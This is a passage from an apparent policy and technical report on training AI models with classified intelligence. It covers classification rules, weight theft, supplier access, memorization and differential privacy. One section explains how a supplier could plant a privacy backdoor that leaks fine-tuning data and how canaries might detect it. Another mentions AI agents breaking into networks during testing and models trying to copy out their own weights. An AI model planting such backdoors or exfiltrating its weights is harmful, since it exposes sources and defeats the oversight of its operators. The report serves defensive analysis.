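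The main precedent is a 1979 case about an article that *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish. Its writer, Howard Morland, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from interviews and public material. The government argued that the danger lay in bringing certain concepts together for the first time, and a judge issued a preliminary injunction against publication. Zhang and Henderson think the case matters for AI because language models bring concepts together all the time. They also note that the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

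In their view, a model that anyone can download might be born secret if people could retrieve nuclear secrets from its weights, or perhaps only the weights responsible for that information would be. If a company keeps the weights to itself and can stop the model from revealing the secrets, only the outputs might be born secret.

Both distinctions are hard to apply. Engineers can't separately label the weights that hold the nuclear information because they can't pick them out, and filters on a model's answers don't always work. For a military model trained on actual weapons data, it would be safer to assume that the weights are Restricted Data too.

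Under the regulations, agencies should already avoid mixing Restricted Data with other classified information in one document where practicable. A document containing Restricted Data cannot be declassified automatically until the Department of Energy removes that designation, and Obama's classification order doesn't override the Atomic Energy Act. A single nuclear weapons report in a training archive could therefore bring the department and the Act into every later decision about the model. The simplest precaution is to remove nuclear data from the archive before training, or to use that data only to train a separate adapter.

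### Marking a file that has no paragraphs

In a classified document, each portion, usually a paragraph, starts with a symbol such as (S) for Secret or (U) for unclassified. A reader can see that the crate count is Secret and the clerk's job is Top Secret, and can quote one without the other, but a model's weights have no such portions.

An agency could ask ISOO to waive portion marking for model weights. Waivers are temporary, and the agency must show that the waiver won't hinder information sharing. Administrative burden is not normally a sufficient reason. For material that can't be marked, the regulations in eCFR also allow an agency to give everyone who holds it written instructions for protecting it. The drive that stores the weights is easier to mark, since its label must show the highest classification of anything on it.

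Engineers also save unfinished copies of a model during training, and these resemble what the regulations call working papers. Staff must date working papers, mark them with the highest classification they contain, and destroy them when they are no longer needed. Papers that are kept for more than 180 days or leave the office that made them need the same markings as a finished document.

The rules for databases are a closer precedent for a model's answers. If software can't determine the actual classification level of a query's results, the results page must show the highest level of anything in the database and a warning that nobody may use the page as a source for derivative classification.

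Under a rule like this, an analyst in the right compartment who asks how many crates came ashore would get the answer "eleven" marked Top Secret, although the number is only Secret. To use it in a Secret summary, she would need to find the original report, check its marking and cite it, so the trained model saves her less time on this kind of work than it seems to. A model with retrieval could show her the passage with its marking.

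A fine-tuned model may also add classification markings by itself, because it was trained on thousands of paragraphs that begin with them. An "(S)" produced this way is a prediction of what usually comes next in such a report, not a classification decision.

### Declassification and records requests

A document that draws on several sources stays classified for the longest classification period among them. Information that would identify a human source has a special marking, 50X1-HUM, and can stay secret for up to 75 years. If the Port Calder report dates from 2026, one mention of the clerk could keep a whole model classified until 2101.

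Other reports in the training data would become public much sooner. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification at the end of their 25th year unless an exemption applies. A reviewer can black out the clerk's name in a paper file and release the rest, but a model's weights contain no readable text to black out. Obama required reviewers to judge classified information by its content and forbade them to exclude it because of the type of record that holds it. He also allowed up to five more years for media that are difficult or costly to review, but neither provision gives reviewers a way to read the weights.

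If the government decided a model had no permanent historical value, the model would stay classified until its scheduled destruction. This is probably the more realistic outcome, since few agencies would want to run a 2026 model decades later. Historians would then lose the chance to test what output it could have produced for the officials who relied on it.

Someone could request the weights under the Freedom of Information Act or request a declassification review. An agency that found secrets in the weights would probably have to withhold the whole file because it couldn't separate the harmless part. It would also have to consult the other agencies whose reports were used in training. If the model's existence is classified, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has one.

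Agencies have a reason to settle a model's label before such a request arrives, because afterward they can classify previously undisclosed information only document by document, with the personal involvement or under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or senior official for classification. The list of training documents might be more useful to request than the weights, because a reviewer can read it line by line and release the harmless entries.

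### What official guidance on AI covers

ISOO (2026) issued Notice 2026-01, its guidance on AI and classified information, on 30 March, thirteen days after O'Donnell's article. Its clearest rule concerns input. Agency staff may not enter classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such information. ISOO also advises agencies to bring their classification staff and technical staff together before deciding what a system may handle, and describes three types of system:

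- An **open** system takes in new information and may change its behaviour or its internal parameters as a result. A chatbot that learns from its users is an example.
- A **closed** system stays the same after deployment unless its developers or administrators change it.
- A **one-way** system, which ISOO also calls asymmetric, can take in outside information but does not pass on what the user enters beyond the session or a boundary that the administrator sets.

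These types help determine where an analyst's prompt might end up, but are less useful for determining what the weights already contain. A frozen model would count as closed whether engineers had fine-tuned it on the whole Port Calder archive or trained it on no classified text. The description of closed systems also fits language models poorly because it includes giving the same output for the same input, which language models often don't do.

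The notice contains no instructions for classifying or marking trained weights. ISOO had issued nine more notices by 4 November, on subjects such as lock combinations, security equipment and declassification. None of their titles refers to AI, and ISOO's summaries of them don't mention model weights. No later public rule on the subject has appeared, though an agency may have internal or classified rules.

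The Pentagon's guidance is older and more technical. DoD (2025) published the second version of its AI cybersecurity guide on 14 July 2025. The guide largely omits differences in classification, except for a reminder that systems used with compartmented intelligence must follow existing policies. Much of it is advice that each part of the department can adapt.

Several parts of that advice are still relevant to weights. Teams should consider the risk that harmless information becomes sensitive when combined, and should discuss it with classification authorities and the owners of the data. They should document where training data came from, partly because this helps to categorize the finished system. They should also review a system's outputs at least at every re-authorization, to see whether it needs a different impact level. That review could catch a model that had begun to reveal more than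 expected. But an impact level determines which security controls a system needs, so raising it wouldn't in itself make a Secret model Top Secret.

DoD's section on decommissioning comes closest to treating weights as classified material. It warns that AI systems aggregate large amounts of data, and it requires staff who dispose of a model to account for its weights, data, test results and software containers. For data stored in the cloud, destroying the encryption keys counts as destroying the data. Staff would have little reason to account for the weights if training left nothing sensitive in them.

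Appendix B of the guide lists threats and the security controls that might reduce them. The threats include model inversion, which means reconstructing a model's training data from its outputs, and membership inference. The controls for models include security labels, output filtering and sanitizing storage media. But the appendix lists spillage response only as a control for the infrastructure, meaning the servers and services around the model. If someone trains a model on a misfiled Top Secret report, cleaning the servers would leave the report's influence in the model's weights, which are much harder to clean.

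The guide also recommends keeping models in a secure catalogue where other teams can find them, use them for different missions or fine-tune them further. Sharing a model trained on intelligence this way would be safe only if the catalogue recorded every classification level and compartment in the training data, and kept them on the record of each fine-tuned version.

### The October 2026 pilot

The Pentagon is turning to AI for help with classification itself. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg called in a 5 October memo for the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed, to be deployed on a small scale within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME would become the single digital reference for all the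 department's original classification decisions.

The Air Force had said in a public notice in August that hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions, many with outdated tools, and that the results include frequent errors and overclassification. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

The pilot covers the classification of information in general, and Lawrence's account doesn't suggest that it will set a rule for weights. A consistent, searchable record of what is secret could still help. The official in the sensor example would learn sooner whether anyone had already classified the blind spot, and testers could check a model's answers against the record.

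On present evidence, software that judged those answers by itself would be much less reliable. Gelbard and Hamilton, in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, trained models at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to sort declassified government documents by their original level. Their best model recognised just over 70% of the Top Secret ones. Their data was limited, and some of the human labels were uncertain. The 2025 result may understate what newer models can do, but a checker with that error rate couldn't safely decide which answers a user with Secret clearance may see.

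Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce over- and underclassification, but could also make mistakes faster. He warned that an adversary might piece together a secret from many separately declassified items, which is the compilation problem.

If engineers fine-tune ACME's model on real classification decisions, its weights will store some of what the Pentagon considers secret. Someone will then have to decide how to classify those weights, as with the models ACME might help to classify. The Pentagon did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's questions about which AI models the pilot would use.

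## Protecting the weights from theft and from the supplier

Aalok Mehta told O'Donnell that if the department set the system up right, there would be "very little risk" of the data surfacing on the internet or getting back to OpenAI. This is plausible for accidental leaks, because a server with no connection to the company can't send it anything. It is less reassuring about a foreign intelligence service that wants the weights, or about a supplier whose staff and software need to be inside for the project to work.

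### What "set up right" requires

After the company hands over a copy of its model, engineers bring it into the accredited data centre. They can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the company's own. If the two match, nobody changed the file on the way, but someone could still have changed it at the company before the company calculated its hash. Engineers also need to bring in outside software to train and run the model. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to attack model weights, including flaws in this software and deliberate tampering in its supply chain.

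The engineers would have to repeat the transfer whenever they wanted a newer model. According to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters that the lead in AI changes hands every month and maybe every week.

Training then has to run on machines with no connection to outside networks. Attackers can still get around this isolation by planting a device or picking up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the machine it is plugged into. It also lists the Iranian nuclear programme among the well-protected organisations that attackers have breached.

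Everything the training produces must stay inside too, and that is more than the finished weights:

- **Checkpoints.** Twenty of these unfinished copies take up 2.8 terabytes for a 140-gigabyte model, and the later ones are nearly as sensitive as the final version.
- **Logs.** Engineers may have the program print the passages it predicts worst, so that they can find faulty data. In an intelligence archive, those passages often contain the secret names and numbers.
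- **Evaluation results.** A file of test questions with the correct answers is a short, readable list of secrets. A thief would probably rather have it than the weights.

An engineer who sends the supplier a crash report could accidentally leak part of a log. Thieves can also steal the weights from a forgotten backup, however well the agency guards the main server.

Analysts have to use the model, so copies of it must run on servers they can reach. The strictest measures in the RAND study keep weights on a completely isolated network except for production use, the everyday running of the model. A military model is built for production use, and the study concludes that protecting it at that level needs more research.

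### What a thief gets

Stealing a model's weights exposes less than stealing the reports it was trained on, because the thief has to extract the reports from the model and will recover only some of their content, mixed with invented details.

However, a thief who has the weights can query the model without limits, filters or monitoring. According to RAND, the thief needs only two other things, computers to run the model and knowledge of its structure, which the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. By the earlier estimate, extracting an eight-digit number that appeared once in training takes about 12 million queries, which would cost at most $3,600 at 60 tokens per query.

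The thief could spend this money and still not identify the right number, which would come out about three times in 12 million answers. If the model were equally likely to produce every other eight-digit number, about 26,000 wrong ones would also come out at least three times, and the thief would need other evidence to tell them apart. By contrast, a number that appeared sixteen times in training would stand out after a few dozen queries.

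The agency would struggle to assess the damage from stolen weights. When documents are stolen, it can check which ones were taken and warn the sources named in them, but it can't tell which names a thief will recover from weights, so it would have to treat every source in the training data as exposed. The danger would also grow as extraction methods improved. If the Port Calder clerk kept working for the CIA for ten years, the thief could keep trying to identify him throughout that time.

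A stolen model would also show how American analysts interpret reports. A government involved in smuggling could describe a planned shipment to the model, see whether the model flagged it as suspicious, and change the plan until it didn't.

### How long it takes to copy

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it over a fast office connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 140 × 8 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

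RAND assumed that frontier models take up terabytes, a size that makes copying them easier to notice or stop. One of the study's stronger measures is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machine that holds the weights. A limit of 1 megabit per second would still allow about 20,000 words of answers a second. The table shows how long various files would take to copy with and without this limit. The small adapter has 20 million parameters, the large one is the 1.9-gigabyte adapter that El Feghali and colleagues used for comparison, and the archive is a million one-page reports stored as plain text.

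| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| Archive | 3 GB | 24 seconds | 7 hours |
| Large adapter | 1.9 GB | 15 seconds | 4 hours |
| Small adapter | 40 MB | 0.3 seconds | 5 minutes |

If transfer speed is limited, copying the full model takes 13 days, which gives guards time to notice. The adapter contains everything the model learned from the classified reports, but it is 3,500 times smaller and takes only five minutes to copy. Although adapters make it easier to separate compartments and to classify the result, they weaken this defence. Some experts whom RAND interviewed thought speed limits very useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious nuisance to legitimate users.

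An adapter is of little use without its base model, so a thief must also steal the base if it is a commercial model that its owner keeps secret. If anyone can download the base, stealing the adapter is enough. Nvidia, one of the eight companies with agreements for the classified networks, has released an open-source series of language models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An agency that trained adapters for such a model would have to guard them as closely as the intelligence reports used to train them.

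An agency keeps its reports in many places under separate permissions, but training puts information from all of them in one file, which makes the weights attractive to a thief. Stealing the weights wouldn't save time, because the report archive is much smaller than the full model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five groups by their skill and resources, and for each group describes a security level that would probably stop it. Each level includes all the measures of those below it.

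| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
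| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, encryption of the weights even during use, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for compartmented Top Secret information, eight independent layers |

A model trained on intelligence from human sources would interest attackers at levels 4 and 5. Level 4 covers institutions that can run more than a hundred operations a year, and level 5 covers the few operations that a major power gives top priority.

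In 2024, RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help reaching it from the national security community, which includes the Pentagon. An accredited data centre for Top Secret work already has guards, vetted staff and isolated networks, which a company would find hard to introduce. But protection equal to Top Secret is only one of many requirements for level 5, which also include formal verification of key hardware and a search for unknown software flaws. Intelligence agencies have also failed to protect some of their own secrets, and RAND's examples of severe breaches include the theft of hacking tools from the CIA.

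The levels come from expert judgment, since nobody has measured how often each set of defences holds. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some believed that level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power. They agreed that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, so an agency with a perfect firewall could still lose the weights to a bribed technician.

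RAND has since extended the scheme. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) keeps the five levels for weights and adds five for the techniques that companies use to build better models. These techniques are short and easy to explain, and they are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories, so a company can't lock them in one server. The paper's main recommendation is compartmentalization, which means fewer people know the whole of anything. Its description of the techniques also fits the secrets in the Port Calder report. An engineer who sees the clerk's job in an evaluation file can still remember it when she leaves the building, and limits on data transfer can't prevent that.

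### What US law requires

RAND's levels are advisory, but *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) sets the main legal requirement. It is part of the annual defense authorization act, which became law on 18 December 2025, and it directs the defense secretary to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover theft, insider threats, tampering and poisoned data. The law's definition of an AI system expressly includes model weights and the data used in development.

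For the most capable systems, contractors will have to provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's legal term for computers that handle intelligence, military command and similar work. The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. The law sets no deadline for the framework and only requires a progress update to Congress within 180 days, which was mid-June 2026. Once the framework exists, the Pentagon must write it into its contract rules and its certification programme for contractors' cybersecurity, according to *CMMC for AI* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

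A fine-tuned model inside a classified data centre would have to meet strict rules even without Section 1513. The section may therefore make the most difference earlier, while the base model is still on the company's own servers and someone could alter it before delivery.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress also gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a cybersecurity policy for AI and asked for a full report on threats and defences by 31 August 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, published three weeks before that deadline, explained that the report is to identify gaps in current practice and any further powers or money the department needs. Section 6601 of the act directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare.

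The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, is more specific. Its contracts clause explicitly covers fine-tuning. Its list of security incidents includes stolen weights, altered checkpoints, poisoned fine-tuning data, supply-chain attacks and serious weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. The Senate referred the bill to the Armed Services Committee.

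### Insiders

The experts in the RAND study broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk. A clearance makes betrayal less likely, but a cleared administrator can do far more damage than a hacker who has to break in first.

RAND's level 3 measures limit what any one employee can do. Staff reach the weights only through software that lets them query the model or start a training run but not copy the file, and sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. Some of the experts wanted to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

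Training a model on an agency's archive also makes theft harder to detect. An employee who steals 5,000 reports usually has to open 5,000 files, which looks unusual in the access logs. Copying an adapter trained on those reports may produce only one log entry, so the agency would need an alarm for that event. An analyst who can't copy anything may still extract secrets by querying the model, so level 3 also limits how many questions one account can ask.

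AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands themselves, could be a new kind of insider threat. OpenAI and Anthropic recently disclosed that semi-autonomous models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, according to The Intercept. Gillibrand's bill counts a model's attempt to copy out its own weights as a security incident. A sensible precaution is to give an agent on a classified network no more access to the stored weights than an ordinary user has.

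### The supplier's people

A supplier differs from other insiders because it has good reasons to have access to the model. Its engineers know how to train and repair it, and government staff may not.

O'Donnell's article described access by company staff as rare, but the published terms for using models to answer questions on classified networks suggest a closer arrangement. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that cleared engineers will work alongside the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". According to The Intercept, the contract documents allow these engineers to work at combatant commands and other places that support fighting. The government blacked out the February amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section.

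OpenAI also runs its own filters and checks around the model and updates the classifiers that detect forbidden uses. The company says this lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects OpenAI's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

To check how the Pentagon uses a company's model, a classifier has to process analysts' questions and the model's answers, and someone has to review what it flags. Closer checking therefore exposes more classified text to the company's staff. With a model fine-tuned on the Port Calder report, the flagged text could include the clerk's job. The information would stay protected if the classifier ran inside the data centre and only people admitted to the compartment read the results, but the company's managers, most of whom presumably lack that access, would then have to rely on their colleagues' account of what happened.

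Another condition limits the data OpenAI's models could train on. OpenAI said in a 2 March update that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service, and that serving them would require a new agreement. Much of the most sensitive intelligence comes from those agencies, but the limit does not clearly cover battlefield assessments from ordinary military commands.

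### Who owns the result, and what flows back

According to O'Donnell, the Pentagon would keep ownership of its data. The base model belongs to the company. Fine-tuned weights combine the two, and neither of The Intercept's articles on the contracts mentions who would own them.

Some civilian purchasing terms address related questions. OpenAI's terms for federal customers, which the reseller Carahsoft publishes, let the customer keep its inputs and own the model's outputs, but tuned weights are neither. The terms generally bar OpenAI from training on customer content, except for fine-tuning done solely for that customer's benefit. The General Services Administration's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* list training and fine-tuning as examples of prohibited uses of government data, and license the AI system to the government only for the duration of the contract.

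If the classified contracts had a similar time limit, full fine-tuning would leave the two sides with a file that neither could use alone. The Pentagon couldn't return it without handing over secrets, and the company might not let the Pentagon keep running a copy of its product. An adapter would be easier to split, because the agency could keep it and delete the base model, but the adapter wouldn't work with another company's model. The break with Anthropic shows that a supplier relationship could end quickly. Any weights trained on an Anthropic model would have become useless to the people who moved to other suppliers.

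A company that copied the tuned weights to improve its commercial models would copy the secrets too. Distillation, in which engineers train one model on another's answers, could also transfer secrets, because those answers may contain facts from the reports. Applying general lessons is much safer. An engineer who learns that a smaller step size works better can use that anywhere without revealing anything about Port Calder. But a table showing that the model had improved most on questions about one port would reveal where the reports came from.

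According to contract terms quoted by The Intercept, one purpose of the military briefings for the companies is "to inform development / release of technologies". This exchange of expertise doesn't permit a company to put classified data in a commercial model, but it does mean that people who have seen classified problems will help design the products. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated human sources of leaks as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, and that casual conversations and conference talks were major risks.

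Any firmer rules may lie in the blacked-out text on OpenAI's "Mission Models" in the papers that The Intercept obtained.

### A base model built to leak

A supplier, or a foreign service that had broken into its network, could also alter a model so that it later leaks the data others train it on. Researchers call such changes privacy backdoors and have demonstrated them on models much smaller than those the Pentagon uses.

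One version turns a small part of the network into a trap. A typical unit in a network calculates

h = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the list of numbers that represents a piece of text at that point, and w and b are weights. When the unit is active, a training step changes w by −η·δ·x, where η is the step size and δ is the rate at which the loss changes with h. The change is therefore a multiple of x. In an ordinary unit, thousands of examples add up and blur together. An attacker can choose w and b so that the unit responds to a single example and the resulting update switches it off for good. Subtracting the old w from the new one then gives a scaled copy of x, from which the attacker may be able to reconstruct the text.

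A supplier already has the original weights but would still need the tuned ones, so isolation defeats this attack unless someone gets them out. Using an adapter also defeats it, because the base weights don't change during training. But an attacker can instead alter the base model so that anything trained on top of it memorizes more of its training data, making secrets easier to extract or confirm through ordinary questions. That attack can work even with an adapter, and it requires only one user willing to ask the questions.

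Nothing in the public record suggests that a Pentagon supplier has done this. An agency could check by training both the delivered model and an unrelated one on the same invented reports containing canaries, then comparing how many canaries can be extracted from each. A large difference would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, because models vary so much in how they memorize. The test would also miss a trap triggered only by real intelligence reports.

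### The September ruling

The government has argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models is a security risk. The majority accepted that argument in the appeals court's 2–1 ruling against Anthropic on 25 September, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

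The dispute was about limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, so the decision is not evidence that Anthropic tampered with a model or took classified data. But the reasoning also applies to other suppliers such as OpenAI, which keeps full discretion over its safety stack and updates parts of it after delivery, giving it a way to influence a model.

The Pentagon has responded by using several suppliers. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Using several suppliers protects the department if one falls behind or withdraws, but it doesn't make classified training safer, because each model trained on the same reports would be another set of weights to guard and would involve another company's engineers. An agency could limit a supplier's influence by freezing the base model before training and refusing any update until its own staff had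 tested it, but its analysts would then have to work with an older model.

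## Reducing memorization and removing secrets after training

A model that stores less of its training data has less to reveal to someone who steals it or to a curious colleague. Engineers can clean the reports before training and limit how much each report changes the weights. They can also try to remove a secret after training, but this is much harder. The evidence for all of these methods comes from unclassified text and mostly from small models.

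### Removing duplicates

Repeated secrets leak far more often than rare ones, so removing repeated text from the training data is probably the easiest protection. Software that looks for matching passages would find a cable that officers had pasted word for word into a dozen summaries. It would probably miss twelve reports that describe the same source in different words, but an agency wouldn't want to delete those anyway.

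Removing frequent secrets may also protect rare ones. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text. They measured exposure, log₂N − log₂r, where r is the correct code's rank when N candidates are ordered from most to least probable according to the model. With 20,000 candidates, exposure runs from 0 to about 14.3. Codes that appeared once had a median exposure of 4.1, or a rank of about 1,200. When the researchers trained the model again with extra codes that appeared eight or sixteen times, the median for the original codes rose to 7.0, or a rank of about 160. Training on the frequent codes may have made the model better at memorizing anything in that format. Source names that always appear in the same field of a report could likewise make each other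 easier to memorize.

### Removing names

Redaction software can replace every name in an archive with a marker. But *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites earlier attacks that reconstructed removed names from the surrounding text with high accuracy.

A report can also identify someone it never names. If Port Calder's roster shows that only two of its 40 clerks were at the *Halden Star*'s berth on the night of the crate count, a foreign service has two suspects. Another report from the same source might describe a fire inspection that only one of the two attended. Neither report would identify him by itself, but a model trained on both could supply both clues. Engineers could remove the dates, the ship and the job as well, but the model would then have much less to learn from.

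Removing a secret from only part of a training example can make memorization worse. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models on pairs of inputs and answers, to predict only the answers. When a four-digit code appeared in both, a 20-billion-parameter model learned to copy it from the input. Even after 64 appearances, median exposure, a measure of memorization, was below 1.2 out of a possible 13.3. When the researchers removed the code from only the input, exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances, because the model had nothing to copy and could lower its error only by storing the code.

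Engineers could make this mistake by running redaction software on the reports but not on the analysts' summaries that serve as target answers. The opposite arrangement, in which the input contains the full report and the model is trained to predict only the analysis, looks promising. The model can copy every name it needs from the input, so training is less likely to make it memorize them. Some risk would remain, since Szep and colleagues found that some hospital patients' names leaked even though they had appeared only in training inputs.

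### Masking words and ordering reports

Engineers can also leave chosen tokens out of the training loss:

L = −Σ m_t log p_t

This is the usual loss summed over all tokens, except that each token's term is multiplied by m_t, which is 0 for a masked token and 1 for any other. If the clerk's job is masked in every report, no training step directly raises its probability, but someone has to find every mention first.

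Goldfish Loss avoids that search by masking tokens at random during training. When the model later reproduces a passage, it has to predict each masked token without having trained on it there, and a wrong prediction can throw off everything that follows. Segal and colleagues describe the method as effective against word-for-word memorization but without any formal guarantee. The mask has to be the same each time a passage appears, or the model will eventually train on every token. A report that words the same fact differently gets a different mask, so the method offers weak protection for a source whom officers have discussed for years.

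The order of the reports also affects memorization. In another experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues, each code appeared eight times. With a constant step size, median exposure was 3.7 for codes in the first fifth of training and 13.3, the maximum, for codes in the last fifth. When the step size shrank toward the end of training, the medians were 8.8 and 1.3. An agency could therefore train on its most sensitive reports last, with very small steps, though the model would probably also learn less of their useful content.

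### What differential privacy guarantees

None of these measures limits what an attacker with a new method might recover. Differential privacy does. A training procedure has this property if adding or removing any one record makes little difference to the model it is likely to produce. Formally, for any two archives S and S′ that differ by one record, and any set O of possible models:

Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

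M is the training procedure, which includes random choices. The number ε limits how much one record can affect the result, and smaller values are stricter. The number δ allows a small amount beyond that limit.

Suppose S includes the Port Calder report, S′ doesn't, and O is the set of all models that answer "a dock clerk" when asked who the CIA's source is. If training without the report produces such a model by luck one time in a thousand, then training with it can do so at most 7.4 times in a thousand at ε = 2, because e² is about 7.4 (ignoring δ). At ε = 5, the limit is 148 in a thousand.

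The usual way to achieve this is to change the ordinary training step:

1. Pick a batch of reports at random.
2. For each report i, calculate the gradient g_i, the list of slopes that shows how its error changes with each weight.
3. Clip the gradient by replacing it with g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖), so that its length is at most C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size.
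5. Use the result to update the weights, as in ordinary training.

With C = 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 5 to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.4 unchanged. The model can still learn a secret gradually over many steps, which is why clipping alone only delayed the leaks in Noor and colleagues' canary experiment. The noise makes it hard to tell whether any one report contributed. Patterns that thousands of reports share add up and stand out from the noise, so the model can still learn them. Software adds up the privacy lost at each step to give ε for the whole run.

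### Guessable secrets and repeated ones

The same ε can give strong protection against one risk and almost none against another, so *Memorization Is Not Extraction* sets separate limits for memorization and extraction. Under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), one record can raise any memorization score between 0 and 1 by at most tanh(ε/2). At ε = 5 this limit is 0.99, close to the largest possible increase of 1.

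For extraction, the limit depends on κ, the chance of guessing the secret without the model. An attacker's chance of success is at most the smaller of e^ε·κ and 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − κ). The table applies this limit to three secrets from the Port Calder example, assuming the attacker gets one guess and all candidates are equally likely beforehand.

| Secret | Chance of a lucky guess | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 5 | Limit at ε = 5, secret in ten reports |
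|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 40 clerks is the source | 2.5% | 18% | 99% | about 100% |
| Which of 40,000 squares in the port holds the warehouse | 0.0025% | 0.02% | 0.4% | about 100% |
| An eight-digit grid reference that could be anywhere | 0.000001% | 0.000007% | 0.00015% | about 100% |

These are upper limits, and actual leakage could be far lower. But at ε = 5 the guarantee barely protects the clerk, because a foreign service already has a short list.

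The last column shows what happens when a secret is spread over several reports. Differential privacy compares archives that differ by one record, so removing ten related records takes ten steps, each of which multiplies the limit by e^ε. Under the pure form, ε = 5 becomes 50, and e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹, so the formula no longer rules anything out. δ also grows if it is above 0. An exact analysis in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* gives a slightly lower limit on memorization for repeated records, but the limit is still practically 1 with these numbers.

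The guarantee therefore did not ensure the absence of leaks that Noor and colleagues measured at 50 copies. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* also reports no measurable memorization in any of 28 private training settings, but the theoretical limit was low enough for the test to reveal a violation in only eight of them.

An agency could instead define a record as everything that concerns one source. The software would then clip the combined gradient of all reports about the Port Calder clerk, and the guarantee would cover them together. Someone would first have to identify every report that concerns him, including those that don't name him. Training would also need more noise or more data to achieve the same ε.

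### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters, is the best-known language model whose entire general training used differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and it did not produce the next 50 for any of them, even approximately.

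The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records, and some documents could appear up to seven times. Seven copies raise ε from 2 to 14 and e^ε to about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

Google's test used random samples, most of which were probably rare. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in a large public text collection. It completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google trained on similar data without differential privacy. With five tries per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. Diwan and colleagues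 could not check which passages were in VaultGemma's training data and had no comparison with unseen text, so some of the completions may have been good guesses. Still, the result fits Sinha and McKenna's explanation.

The protection came at a high cost in performance. The table shows percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
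| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

Sinha and McKenna say VaultGemma is comparable in usefulness to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design. The largest loss was in recalling facts.

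VaultGemma's training also depended on a very large dataset. Each of its 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences, but the dataset had 13 trillion tokens, so a typical sequence was used only about four times. In an archive of a million one-page reports, batches of that size would include each report in about half of all updates. An agency would have to use fewer updates, smaller batches or much more noise, all of which would make it harder for the model to learn.

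Using VaultGemma as a base model wouldn't solve the problem, because its guarantee covers only the data Google trained it on. That is why it could still leak canaries after ordinary fine-tuning in Noor and colleagues' experiment.

### Private fine-tuning and false answers

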